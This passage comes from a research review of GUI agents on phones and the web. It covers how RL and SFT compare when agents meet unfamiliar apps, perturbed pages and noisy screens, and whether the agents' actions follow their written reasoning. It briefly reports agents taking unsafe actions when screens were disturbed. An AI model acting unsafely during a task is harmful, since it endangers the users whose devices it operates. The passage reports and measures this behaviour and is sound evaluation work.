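The only reward comes at the end, so every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent opens the wrong menu, goes back and then finishes the task, the update makes the wrong tap more likely along with the correct ones. Training can distinguish the wrong tap from the correct ones only over many attempts.

Gu and colleagues left different things out of training in three experiments while keeping average difficulty about the same. The gains are relative to the agent before RL.

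| New in the test | Test tasks | Gain in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Details only, e.g. another name and number | 234 | 21.8 points |
| Type of task, in familiar apps | 54 | 15.7 points |
| Apps | 48 | 8.3 points |

The gain shrinks as the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. In the two harder experiments, test success levelled off early while training success kept rising, so the later training mostly improved performance on familiar material. Some skills did carry over, such as deleting a named recipe from a list, which the agent learned apparently with help from training tasks that involved finding a food by name.

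The 8.3-point gain on new apps is fragile because it amounts to four more tasks out of 48. Each type of task appears three times, so as few as two types could account for it. The apps were new to the RL stage, but UI-TARS's earlier training may have included some of them. PPO gave the same gain, so the gain is less likely to be a fluke of one algorithm.

Gu and colleagues then gave the agent 50 further updates on eight tasks from each new app. Success rose by another 10.4 points when a separate copy practised on each app, 6.3 points more than when one model practised on all of them together. The practice tasks differed from the test tasks in their details but apparently not in their type, so this test resembles the easiest of the three experiments.

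The study doesn't settle whether RL works better than SFT, because no copy of the agent received more SFT on the same tasks. In a longer run that gradually introduced harder tasks, the agent's success rate across all 116 AndroidWorld task types rose from 23.0% to 49.1%, but the comparison is again with the agent before RL.

Unfamiliar apps remain a problem for other phone agents. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested 13 of them on the same kinds of task in AndroidWorld's apps and in other apps of the same category. Average success fell from 46.0% in AndroidWorld's apps to 32.7% in the others. With newly written tasks it fell by almost the same amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%, so familiarity with AndroidWorld's task wording can't explain the drop. The other apps may be harder to use, however.

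### Larger models and more varied training

ByteDance trained a much larger agent on a wider range of software. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. Its GUI training with RL consisted mostly of browser tasks and used PPO, which gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in ByteDance's tests. When a task had a known answer, another language model compared the agent's answer with it. For open-ended web tasks, UI-TARS-2 graded the attempts itself from the text history and the last five screenshots.

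On 300 attempts labelled by people, this grader scored 83.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. It passed a relatively large number of failed attempts. ByteDance's researchers believe training worked anyway because failed attempts often contain many correct steps.

RL raised the agent's success rate from 83.7% to 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of browser tasks, from 43.0% to 47.5% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. The last two gains suggest that browser skills transfer. The report calls these gains out-of-distribution, but the model's earlier training had included both desktops and phones.

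In a stricter test, *WebGym* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with RL on nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites and tested it only on websites absent from training. Success rose from 26.2% to 42.9%, about twice the gain Gu and colleagues found on new apps. The studies differ in model, platform and grading, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gu and colleagues trained on only 12 apps, and a habit that works in 12 apps is much less likely to work across many websites. Varied RL tasks may help agents generalize, as varied prompts helped SFT in Sokoban.

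## Changed web pages and spatial instructions: the GUI-Perturbed test of three related models

An unfamiliar website differs from familiar ones in many ways at once, so an agent's failure there doesn't show which difference caused it. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) varied the page and the wording of the instruction separately and recorded where three models clicked. The models share a base model and differ only in their later training, so the test also provides evidence on whether RL helps.

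### Three models and 390 clicks

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general VLM and the base for the other two models. ByteDance trained it further on interfaces to make UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and a team led by Salesforce trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further with RL to make GTA1-7B.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this last stage in *GTA1*. They used GRPO on 70,000 examples, each a screenshot with an instruction. The model made eight attempts at each example and earned a reward only for clicks inside the target's box. They argue that SFT suits this task poorly because SFT's training examples give the centre of a button as the answer, so the loss penalises a click elsewhere on the button even though that click would work. GTA1 outputs only a pair of coordinates. In a full agent, a separate planner such as OpenAI's o3 decides what to do, and GTA1 finds where on the screen to do it.

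The test pages come from Mind2Web, a collection of archived websites with recorded tasks. The archives preserve each page's code, so Wang and colleagues could alter a page and render it again. They used 390 steps, each in four versions:

- the original page
- a restyled page with a new visual theme and reordered buttons
- the page at 70% browser zoom
- the page with its text at 80% of the usual size, but no smaller than 11 pixels

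Each version came with two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to a landmark, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Each model answered with and without CoT, which makes 16 conditions and 6,240 answers per model. An answer is correct if the click lands inside the target's box. The model sees a single screen with no earlier steps, so a wrong click can't result from an earlier mistake.

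### Direct and relational instructions

The table gives accuracy on the original pages, averaged over the runs with and without CoT. ScreenSpot-v2 is a standard grounding benchmark with one fixed instruction per screenshot.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct | Relational | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 points |
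| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 points |

On ScreenSpot-v2 the three models are within 4 points of each other, but on relational instructions they are 31 points apart.

A relational instruction leaves out the target's name, so the model has to find the landmark, look in the right direction and pick an element of the right type. With a direct instruction, it can often succeed by matching words in the instruction to words on the screen. This shortcut can still fail. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model told to click the "First Name" text box clicked the label above it. The gap between scores on the two kinds of instruction shows that high scores on direct instructions require little spatial reasoning. Because word matching still uses the current screen, the gap doesn't show that the models have memorised where buttons are.

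Ambiguous instructions may have caused some of the misses, since a page can have several buttons above the same field. Wang and colleagues reviewed every step by hand and rejected ambiguous ones, but they don't report how often people click the right element. Any remaining ambiguity could lower all three relational scores, though it is unlikely to explain the differences between the models, which all received the same instructions.

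The models also did better when the target was to the right of the landmark than when it was to the left or above. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more instructions with the target on the right, or that the order in which the model receives the image patches may matter.

### Flipped answers and net change

A changed page can spoil some answers and repair others. If $b$ is the number of answers that go from correct to wrong, $c$ the number that go from wrong to correct, and $n$ the number of pairs, then

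$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{net loss} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

For each change to the page, the three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning settings give 12 comparisons of 390 pairs each, or 4,680 pairs in total.

| Change to the page | Spoiled ($b$) | Repaired ($c$) | Flip rate | Net loss | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
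| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Restyling changed the outcome in about one case in seven but barely changed average accuracy. A developer who compared only the averages before and after a redesign would miss the many clicks that used to work and now fail. Restyling produced only one statistically significant result, which is about what chance would produce in 12 tests at the 5% level.

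Some flips have causes other than the new design. The paper contains two evaluations of the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5, with 248 flips under zoom in one and 238 in the other, so some answers would probably change even if the model saw the same page twice. The software also chose the landmark after altering the page, so reordering the buttons could change the relational instruction too.

Zoom is the only change that clearly hurt performance on average. GTA1 lost 3.6 points on direct instructions and 7.9 on relational ones, UI-TARS-1.5 lost 6.2 and 5.4, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 3.3 and 4.9. In a blog post about the study, Wang and colleagues show UI-TARS-1.5 clicking the correct "View Deal" button for a flight at normal size but a fake one in an advertisement at 70% zoom.

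Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised positions at a fixed scale. They report seeing clicks on whatever element now occupies the target's old place, but don't say how often. On Agent-ScanKit's enlarged screens, however, UI-TARS-1.5 almost never clicked its old position. The smaller size of the buttons may be a simpler explanation. At 70% zoom a button has about half its former area ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. Restyling is arguably a better test of remembered positions because it reorders the buttons, and it caused little net loss.

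### When written reasoning helps a click

CoT helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions but tended to hurt them on direct ones. It made GTA1 worse on both. Wang and colleagues give exact figures for only some conditions, but others can be calculated from their averages. The table treats 92.8%, the higher of UI-TARS-1.5's two direct scores, as the score without CoT.

| Model and instruction | Without CoT | With CoT |
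|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| GTA1, relational | 68.5% | 63.1% |

For UI-TARS-1.5, CoT narrowed the gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points. About 11 points of the reduction came from better relational answers and the rest from worse direct ones.

The difference between the two kinds of instruction makes sense, because "the button above 'Email'" involves an intermediate step, finding "Email", that the model can write down and use. When the instruction names the button directly, there is no such step, so extra text can only distract the model. In one example, a model that had to click an image labelled "Verizon" wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details section, then clicked a different image at the bottom of the screen.

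Reasoning didn't guarantee the right click on relational instructions either. When asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", a model correctly wrote that this was "Interactions" but clicked a link on the right.

GTA1's losses may come more from its output format than from RL. Yang and colleagues trained it to output only coordinates and capped its answers at 32 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. GTA1 has no reasoning prompt, so Wang and colleagues adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5. They leave open whether the RL objective or the output format caused the losses.

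Yang and colleagues also trained versions of GTA1 with an added reward for writing a thought first. These scored 46.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 50.1% for the version without thoughts, but were within a point of it on two other grounding benchmarks. Thoughts did help on live phone tasks, where the model also had to take account of the goal and its earlier steps. A separate 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained on AndroidControl completed 44% of AndroidWorld's tasks with thoughts and 39% without, although its grounding accuracy was about the same either way. Both studies therefore found that writing thoughts helps when the model has to combine several pieces of information but does little for finding a named element.

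### Attempts to train the weakness away

Varied prompts had stopped SFT models from ignoring renamed commands in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent for screens by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on altered web pages. They used SFT with rank-8 LoRA, which trained only 0.042% of the parameters. The table gives accuracy on the original pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction and both reasoning settings, and the drop in accuracy under zoom.

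| Training data | Examples | Accuracy | Loss under zoom, direct / relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.3% | 5.6 / 5.4 points |
| Restyled pages | 6,500 | 63.1% | 5.8 / 5.6 |
| Zoomed pages and smaller text | 6,500 | 63.1% | 5.8 / 6.0 |
| All three changes | 6,500 | 63.1% | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| Original and changed pages, one pass | 24,935 | 62.9% | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| Original and changed pages, three passes | 24,935 | 61.4% | 5.9 / 5.8 |
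| Screens from five existing datasets | 25,000 | 62.9% | 5.8 / 5.4 |

None of the runs made the model more robust to zoom, even when the training pages were themselves zoomed. Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as degradation, but most of the changes in average accuracy are too small to distinguish from no effect, except in the run with three passes over the larger set. Moving to the larger set also lowered the score on ScreenSpot-v2's desktop screens by about 6 points, which suggests that the model was losing some of its earlier skill.

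These runs provide little evidence about training in general because they cover only one model, one method and one very small adapter. Wang and colleagues claim only that this default recipe fails. A larger update, or RL on the same altered pages, might work.

### Did reinforcement learning repair what imitation damaged?

Relational accuracy fell from 45.0% in Qwen2.5-VL to 35.0% in UI-TARS-1.5 and rose to 65.8% in GTA1. Wang and colleagues treat UI-TARS-1.5 as a product of SFT and DPO. They infer that SFT on interface data can damage spatial reasoning and that RL with a reward for correct clicks teaches it better. They are more pessimistic in their blog post, where they write that more interface training "does not fix any of this".

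The claim about SFT depends on how ByteDance trained UI-TARS-1.5, and the company has not published the recipe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and take the training stages from the paper on the original UI-TARS. In its announcement of the model, however, ByteDance Seed (2025) credits "reinforcement learning techniques" with a significant improvement and with the model's ability to think before it acts. The model card, *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, also attributes the model's reasoning to RL. Cheng and colleagues class UI-TARS-1.5 as an RL agent, which fits these statements.

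It is unclear how much RL the open 7-billion-parameter version received. The announcement doesn't name an algorithm, a reward or a dataset, and its results seem to belong to another version of the model. It reports 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 42.0% for the open version. But if ByteDance's account applies to the open version at all, the drop from 45.0% to 35.0% followed a mix of methods that included RL, so it can't be attributed to SFT alone.

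Other tests also cast doubt on the idea that UI-TARS-1.5 lost spatial skill in general. Yang and colleagues report results on OSWorld-G, a set of desktop grounding tasks with a category for understanding layout. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) described each of 100 elements on Windows screens in about 17 ways, using appearance, position or both. One example is "Click Pictures to left of Online Pictures".

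| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GTA1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Perturbed, relational instructions | 45.0% | 35.0% | 65.8% |
| OSWorld-G, layout understanding | 41.9% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| Jandial and colleagues' varied descriptions | 58.8% | 79.4% | Not tested |

In both of the other tests, UI-TARS-1.5 beats its base model by about 20 points. In OSWorld-G's layout category, GTA1's RL stage added almost nothing. These tests differ from GUI-Perturbed because many of Jandial and colleagues' descriptions name the target or mention how it looks. UI-TARS-1.5 may have become better at using those clues and worse at finding a target from a landmark alone, which would be a narrower loss than damage to spatial reasoning.

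The evidence that GTA1's extra training helped with relational instructions is stronger. GTA1 scores 21 points higher than the original Qwen2.5-VL, so the training did more than restore a lost ability. But the training introduced new data and a new output format along with RL. Only 14.2% of the examples were web pages, but some of the others may have taught the relevant skill. About 4,000 came from UI-Vision, one of several datasets that Jandial and colleagues say include less direct instructions, such as "click the left icon". GTA1 can also give only one kind of answer, whereas UI-TARS-1.5 can choose to scroll, wait or ask the user for help, none of which can hit the target.

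One fine-tuning run partly controls for the data. It started from the same model as GTA1 and used 25,000 existing screens from the same five datasets that Yang and colleagues used. SFT on these screens left average accuracy at 62.9%, while GTA1 reached 79.3%. This favours RL, but the SFT run used about a third as many examples and a tiny adapter. A fair comparison would train UI-TARS-1.5 on the same examples by SFT and by GRPO, with the same output format and the same number of trainable parameters.

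Training with the click reward did not teach GTA1 to refuse requests. It scored 0% on the OSWorld-G requests that a model should refuse, as did UI-TARS-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GTA1's training examples always had a target to click, so it could never earn a reward by declining to click.

### Full tasks on noisy screens

Wang and colleagues tested single clicks by models from 2025 and did not test commercial agents. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran full tasks with newer models, comparing seven agent frameworks (the software that passes screens to a model and carries out its actions) on clean and disturbed versions of 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Six frameworks ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, though newer models have since overtaken both. Each agent had three attempts of up to 10 steps at each task, which counted as completed if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5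 judged the attempts and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample.

All seven agents did worse on the disturbed screens, with relative drops from 13.8% to 78.6%. The best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative drop of 16.6%. AppAgent had the largest drop, completing 14 of the 35 phone tasks on clean screens and 3 on disturbed ones. Mobile-Agent-E also completed 14 on clean screens but 9 on disturbed ones, so the two agents differed greatly in robustness despite their equal scores on clean screens.

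The 42 types of disturbance fall into four groups:

| Disturbance | What it affects | Relative drop in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | How elements look or where they appear | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | How controls respond | 23.1% |
| Logical | What labels and content mean | 26.7% |
| Temporal | When things appear, including delays and interruptions | 35.3% |

Visual changes did the least harm, and some, such as turning the page grey and blurry, made almost no difference. This fits the small net effect of restyling in GUI-Perturbed. Incoming calls and notifications were among the disturbances that reduced the success rate to zero. An agent that acts on a screenshot taken before a call arrives is using out-of-date information, which is a different problem from relying on a memorised pattern.

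The agents also took different routes when the screen was disturbed. Wu and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean-screen run into the disturbed one, then divided by the length of the clean run. The ratio averaged 0.81 even when both runs succeeded. Two runs on a clean screen would also differ, so the disturbances explain only part of the difference. A different route can also be sensible. Self-Operating Computer had the highest ratio, 1.34, and the best success rate under noise.

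Some of the detours were unsafe. The share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

### The same request on different users' phones

Screens also vary without any fault or redesign, because each user has different messages, orders and recommendations. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) created ten simulated users and filled ten phone apps with content to suit each one. They gave six agents, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same 120 kinds of request on every user's phone. Half of these had the same target for everyone, and the other half had a target from the user's own content.

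UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time, but it succeeded for all ten users on only 22.5% of the requests. So more than half of its successes were on requests it failed for at least one other user. Some of that inconsistency may be random variation between runs.

The failures were more common on screens with personal content, where UI-TARS-1.5 achieved 65.4% of the intermediate goals, compared with 79.7% on screens that look the same for everyone. Agents often chose the wrong item from a list, especially when the right one was not yet visible. In one case, an agent opened a post with a similar title when it should have kept scrolling.

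Park and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with SFT on demonstrations, followed by GRPO. Each GRPO group contained four attempts at the same kind of request, two on each of two users' phones. The reward covered only the intermediate goals on personalised screens. The test used the same apps and kinds of request, but new users.

| Model | Average success | Success for all ten users |
|---|---|---|
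| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 22.5% (27 of 120 requests) |
| After SFT | 55.1% | 20.0% (24) |
| After SFT and GRPO | 64.5% | 27.5% (33) |

SFT raised the agent's average but not its consistency across users, while the GRPO stage improved both. This is more direct evidence for RL than the comparison of UI-TARS-1.5 with GTA1, because the base model, the apps and the way of acting stayed the same. The evidence is still incomplete, since no copy of the model received more SFT instead of GRPO, and the gain in consistency amounts to nine requests.

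The benefit of RL also depended on how many users' phones the model practised on. After ten rounds of training, a model that had practised on eight users' phones did 9.7 points better on new users than one that had practised on a single user's. Doubling the training from five rounds to ten helped with eight users but lowered success by more than 2 points with two or five users. With so few users, repeated practice seems to have taught the model habits that suited their particular screens.

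## Written reasoning in phone agents: whether it helps and whether actions follow it

On GUI-Perturbed's web pages, written reasoning helped two of three models with relational instructions and tended to hurt when the instruction named the button. Phone tasks mix both kinds of step with other decisions, such as whether to scroll or whether the task is finished. Reasoning helps there only if it identifies the right action and the agent then takes it. One line of research compares agents with and without reasoning, and another checks whether agents' actions match what they wrote.

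### Two commercial models from early 2025

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, tested two pairs of commercial models. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off and with it on, at a budget of 1,024 tokens. The other was Gemini 2.0 Flash and the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The Gemini pair isolates the effect of reasoning less well because the two are separate models, which may differ in other ways.

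The tests cover locating one element on ScreenSpot's phone screens, single steps from AndroidControl, and full tasks from AndroidWorld. Each table cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Benchmark | Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | Box around the target, relative coordinates | 50.2% → 21.5% | 27.5% → 11.4% |
| | Box around the target, in pixels | 14.9% → 13.6% | 2.8% → 2.8% |
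| | Centre point | 53.0% → 23.3% | 6.4% → 15.0% |
| AndroidControl | Goal only | 40.8% → 42.6% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| | Step instruction only | 64.8% → 65.6% | 59.4% → 63.8% |
| | Goal and step instruction | 62.8% → 63.6% | 58.2% → 60.8% |
| | Goal and earlier actions | 46.0% → 45.6% | 43.0% → 44.0% |
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot with numbered elements | 35.3% → 32.8% | 55.2% → 64.7% |
| | Agent M3A with a text list of elements | 25.9% → 23.2% | 44.8% → 50.0% |
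| | Agent T3A with a text list of elements | 39.7% → 36.2% | 54.3% → 58.6% |

The large drops on ScreenSpot may come from models giving coordinates in the wrong format. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 although the prompt asked for pixels. It scored 3.1%, but converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%. A similar error could explain part of Gemini 2.0's fall from 53.0% to 23.3%. Claude's 6.4% without reasoning also looks more like a format problem than an inability to find buttons.

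Single-step results on AndroidControl hardly changed. In all three AndroidWorld set-ups, Claude improved and Gemini got slightly worse. Claude's best result, 64.7%, was a record in March 2025, but its gains were almost entirely on easy and medium tasks. AndroidWorld is no longer very difficult for the best systems. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% for a system that divides each task among several agents.

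### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average changed little, but results on individual tasks changed much more. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed only without reasoning (lost) and only with it (gained).

| Benchmark and set-up | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, box in pixels | Gemini | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| AndroidControl, goal only | Gemini | 8.4% | 10.2% |
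| AndroidControl, goal only | Claude | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| AndroidWorld, numbered elements | Gemini | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| AndroidWorld, numbered elements | Claude | 0.9% | 10.4% |

With boxes in pixels, Gemini's accuracy fell by just over one percentage point, but the outcome changed on 22% of the questions. Gemini was right in both versions on only 3.4% of the questions, not much more than the 2% on which two unrelated models with the same scores would both be right.

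Claude's best result on AndroidWorld is the exception. With reasoning, it completed 12 tasks that it failed without reasoning, and failed one that it completed without it. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. Claude gained 13 tasks and lost 7 in one of the other two set-ups, and gained 11 and lost 6 in the other. Both of those splits could easily be chance.

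Zhang, Gao and Xu examined all 67 AndroidControl cases in which Claude was marked right without reasoning and wrong with it. In 32 of them, the new action differed from the recorded one but could also have led to the goal. In another 10, Claude tried to go back and check an earlier condition, because the benchmark shows only one screen at a time. Another 8 had unclear instructions. The remaining 17 were real mistakes, including 6 where Claude reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning.

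Recorded benchmarks therefore exaggerate the harm of reasoning. They may also exaggerate the benefit, because in some of the cases where reasoning improved the result, the agent may only have switched to the recorded route. The researchers did not examine the cases that improved.

Some of the changed outcomes are only variation between runs. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, separated this noise from the effect of reasoning. They sampled 512 answers to each of 3,438 recorded steps, with and without reasoning, which gave a good estimate of how often a model gets a particular step right.

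Reasoning helped on steps where the model had been unreliable and hurt where it had been reliable. Part of this is unavoidable, because accuracy can only fall on a step the model always gets right. But the losses outweighed the gains when the model had one attempt. By eight attempts, the model did better with reasoning than without it.

Reasoning can lower a model's success rate on a single attempt but raise its chance of succeeding at least once in several. Suppose a model without reasoning always gets one step right and always gets another wrong. With reasoning, it gets the first right 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average on one attempt falls from 50% to 45%. But its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1 - 0.3^8 \approx 100\%$ for the first step and $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$ for the second. These average about 92%, compared with 50% without reasoning.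 On a phone, repeated attempts are little help if the step sends a message or pays a bill, although an agent can often go back from a wrong menu.

### Tests on newer models

Qu and colleagues also tested each of four open models with its thinking mode off and on. The table gives the share of steps that matched the recording, first without reasoning and then with it. CAGUI and HyperTrack contain tasks in Chinese apps.

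| Model | AndroidControl (goal only) | GUI-Odyssey | AITZ | CAGUI | HyperTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 69.0 → 65.8 | 70.3 → 56.6 | 66.8 → 57.8 | 63.8 → 65.3 | 78.0 → 72.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 70.0 → 68.7 | 67.1 → 59.7 | 66.9 → 60.2 | 61.6 → 68.0 | 76.4 → 74.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 72.7 → 72.0 | 65.2 → 61.3 | 63.3 → 60.3 | 59.4 → 60.3 | 67.7 → 64.0 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 76.1 → 75.6 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 61.8 → 58.6 | 66.4 → 65.0 | 72.4 → 67.1 |

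Reasoning lowered the score in 17 of 20 comparisons. All the comparisons used recorded tasks, so some of the steps marked wrong were probably valid alternatives, as they were for Claude.

Results on live phones are more favourable. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) compares versions of the same models trained to answer directly or to think first. On AndroidWorld, thinking raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 57.3% to 63.7% and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B from 69.0% to 71.6%. It made no difference to GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and lowered the score of the largest Qwen3-VL by 1.7 points. But on the harder MobileWorld, the thinking versions of GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 8.5 points lower at 8 billion parameters and 4 points lower at 32 billion.

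Thinking did not make agents more robust either. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B completed 62.7% of undisturbed tasks and the direct version completed 52.1%. Anomalies during the task lowered these rates by 6.1 and 5.8 points, respectively.

Scores depend heavily on the test set-up. When *AndroidFlux* (2026) reran AndroidWorld, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B completed 29.3% of the tasks, compared with its published 63.7%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. A difference of a few points between versions means little unless the same team tested both in the same way.

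There is less evidence on the commercial models of 2026. The closest test with reasoning on and off is PointerBench, which measures single clicks on desktop screens, at precise positions in spreadsheets, documents and professional software. Reasoning at a low budget raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 51.6% to 70.8% and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol from 67.5% to 77.3%. A medium budget added less than 2 points more for either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 68.7% to 66.9% with a low budget but reached 72.2% with a medium one. Reasoning no longer seems to damage grounding the way it did for Gemini 2.0, at least on this benchmark.

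How much reasoning helps depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested models on 161 general agent tasks, not phone tasks, and counted a task as passed only if all three attempts succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.6 points higher with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, while GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points across all budgets.

### The cost of reasoning at every step

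Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 3.11 to 14.78 times longer across the set-ups that Zhang, Gao and Xu tested. On ScreenSpot, the average answer grew from 37.6 to 238.5 tokens. A phone agent reasons at each step, so in a 14-step task the user waits through 14 rounds of reasoning. *AndroidLens* (2025) adds that some apps require a quick second tap, for example to confirm leaving the app, and that slow agents often miss it.

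An agent can save tokens by keeping its reasoning inside the model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, trained eight extra internal vectors to resemble the activations of a model that had read a written chain-of-thought. The trained model then outputs its action directly. With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on OSWorld-G, the desktop grounding test, rose from 57.6% to 63.1%. Some of that gain may come from the added training on actions, which requires no reasoning data.

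### Execution gaps and reasoning gaps

An agent that pays for reasoning should at least act on it. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues measured how often phone agents do. They score each step twice. Exact match (EM) checks whether the agent's action $a_n$ is the same as the recorded action $a_n^*$. Ground-truth alignment (GTA) checks whether the written reasoning $c_n$ implies the recorded action:

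$$\text{EM}_n = \mathbb{1}\left[a_n = a_n^*\right], \qquad \text{GTA}_n = \mathbb{1}\left[f(c_n) = a_n^*\right]$$

Here $f(c_n)$ is the action that a judge model derives from the reasoning. Both scores require the right type of action and the right details. Together they allow four outcomes:

| | Reasoning implies the recorded action | Reasoning implies something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Action matches the recording** | Ideal | Reasoning gap |
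| **Action differs from the recording** | Execution gap | Both wrong |

Real cases show what these labels cover, and how strict they are:

- **Ideal:** UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote that it would use the option to add an item to the cart, and clicked within about 50 pixels of the recorded position.
- **Execution gap:** An agent in the Pinterest app wrote that it would tap the visible "+" button, then issued a command to launch an app. This example comes from Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*.
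- **Reasoning gap:** UI-TARS-1.5-7B, asked to find news podcasts in the New York Times app, wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner. It pressed the phone's own back button, as in the recording.
- **Both wrong:** The same agent, asked for the best-rated table lamp in a shop, decided to close a discount pop-up first and clicked to do so. The recording has a click elsewhere.

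The last two are hardly failures of reasoning, because either back button would probably have returned to the previous page, and closing a pop-up is sensible.

Since both scores share the ideal cases, the difference between them equals the difference between the two gaps:

$$\text{GTA} - \text{EM} = \text{execution gap} - \text{reasoning gap}$$

Dong and colleagues tested six open agents on three sets of recorded tasks. Each cell below gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps.

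| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl (goal only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

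The reasoning was right more often than the action in 14 of the 18 agent-dataset pairs. GUI-Owl-7B got 39% of CAGUI's steps wrong, and the judge found that its reasoning pointed to the right action in more than half of those failures. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agents often identify the right action in their reasoning but take a wrong one.

The reverse gap was larger for AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ and CAGUI and for the two older UI-TARS agents on AITZ. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from SFT, in which the agent learns which action goes with a screen and produces it regardless of what it has just written. They add that AITZ's example thoughts are long and sometimes inconsistent, so training on them does little to teach a model to rely on them. Such shortcuts would be memorised patterns in the sense used in the earlier probes, because the right answer would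 not depend on the reasoning.

Larger models do not clearly avoid the problem. Dong and colleagues write that both gaps shrink steadily as UI-TARS grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and that the execution gap on AndroidControl still exceeds 10% at 72 billion. But their appendix gives an execution gap of about 9.2% for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same dataset, so these two claims can't both be true. For GUI-Owl, moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the execution gap on two datasets but increased it on AITZ.

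### How far to trust the judge

The judge is AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the six agents in the test. It receives the reasoning with the current screenshot and recent history, because a phrase such as "the confirm button below" can't be located without the screen. But with the screenshot, a capable judge may find the right action by itself. The reasoning would then be scored as correct even though it did not contain that action, and an ordinary mistake would be counted as an execution gap. According to its formula, the judge does not receive the user's goal, which limits this risk, although written reasoning often restates the goal.

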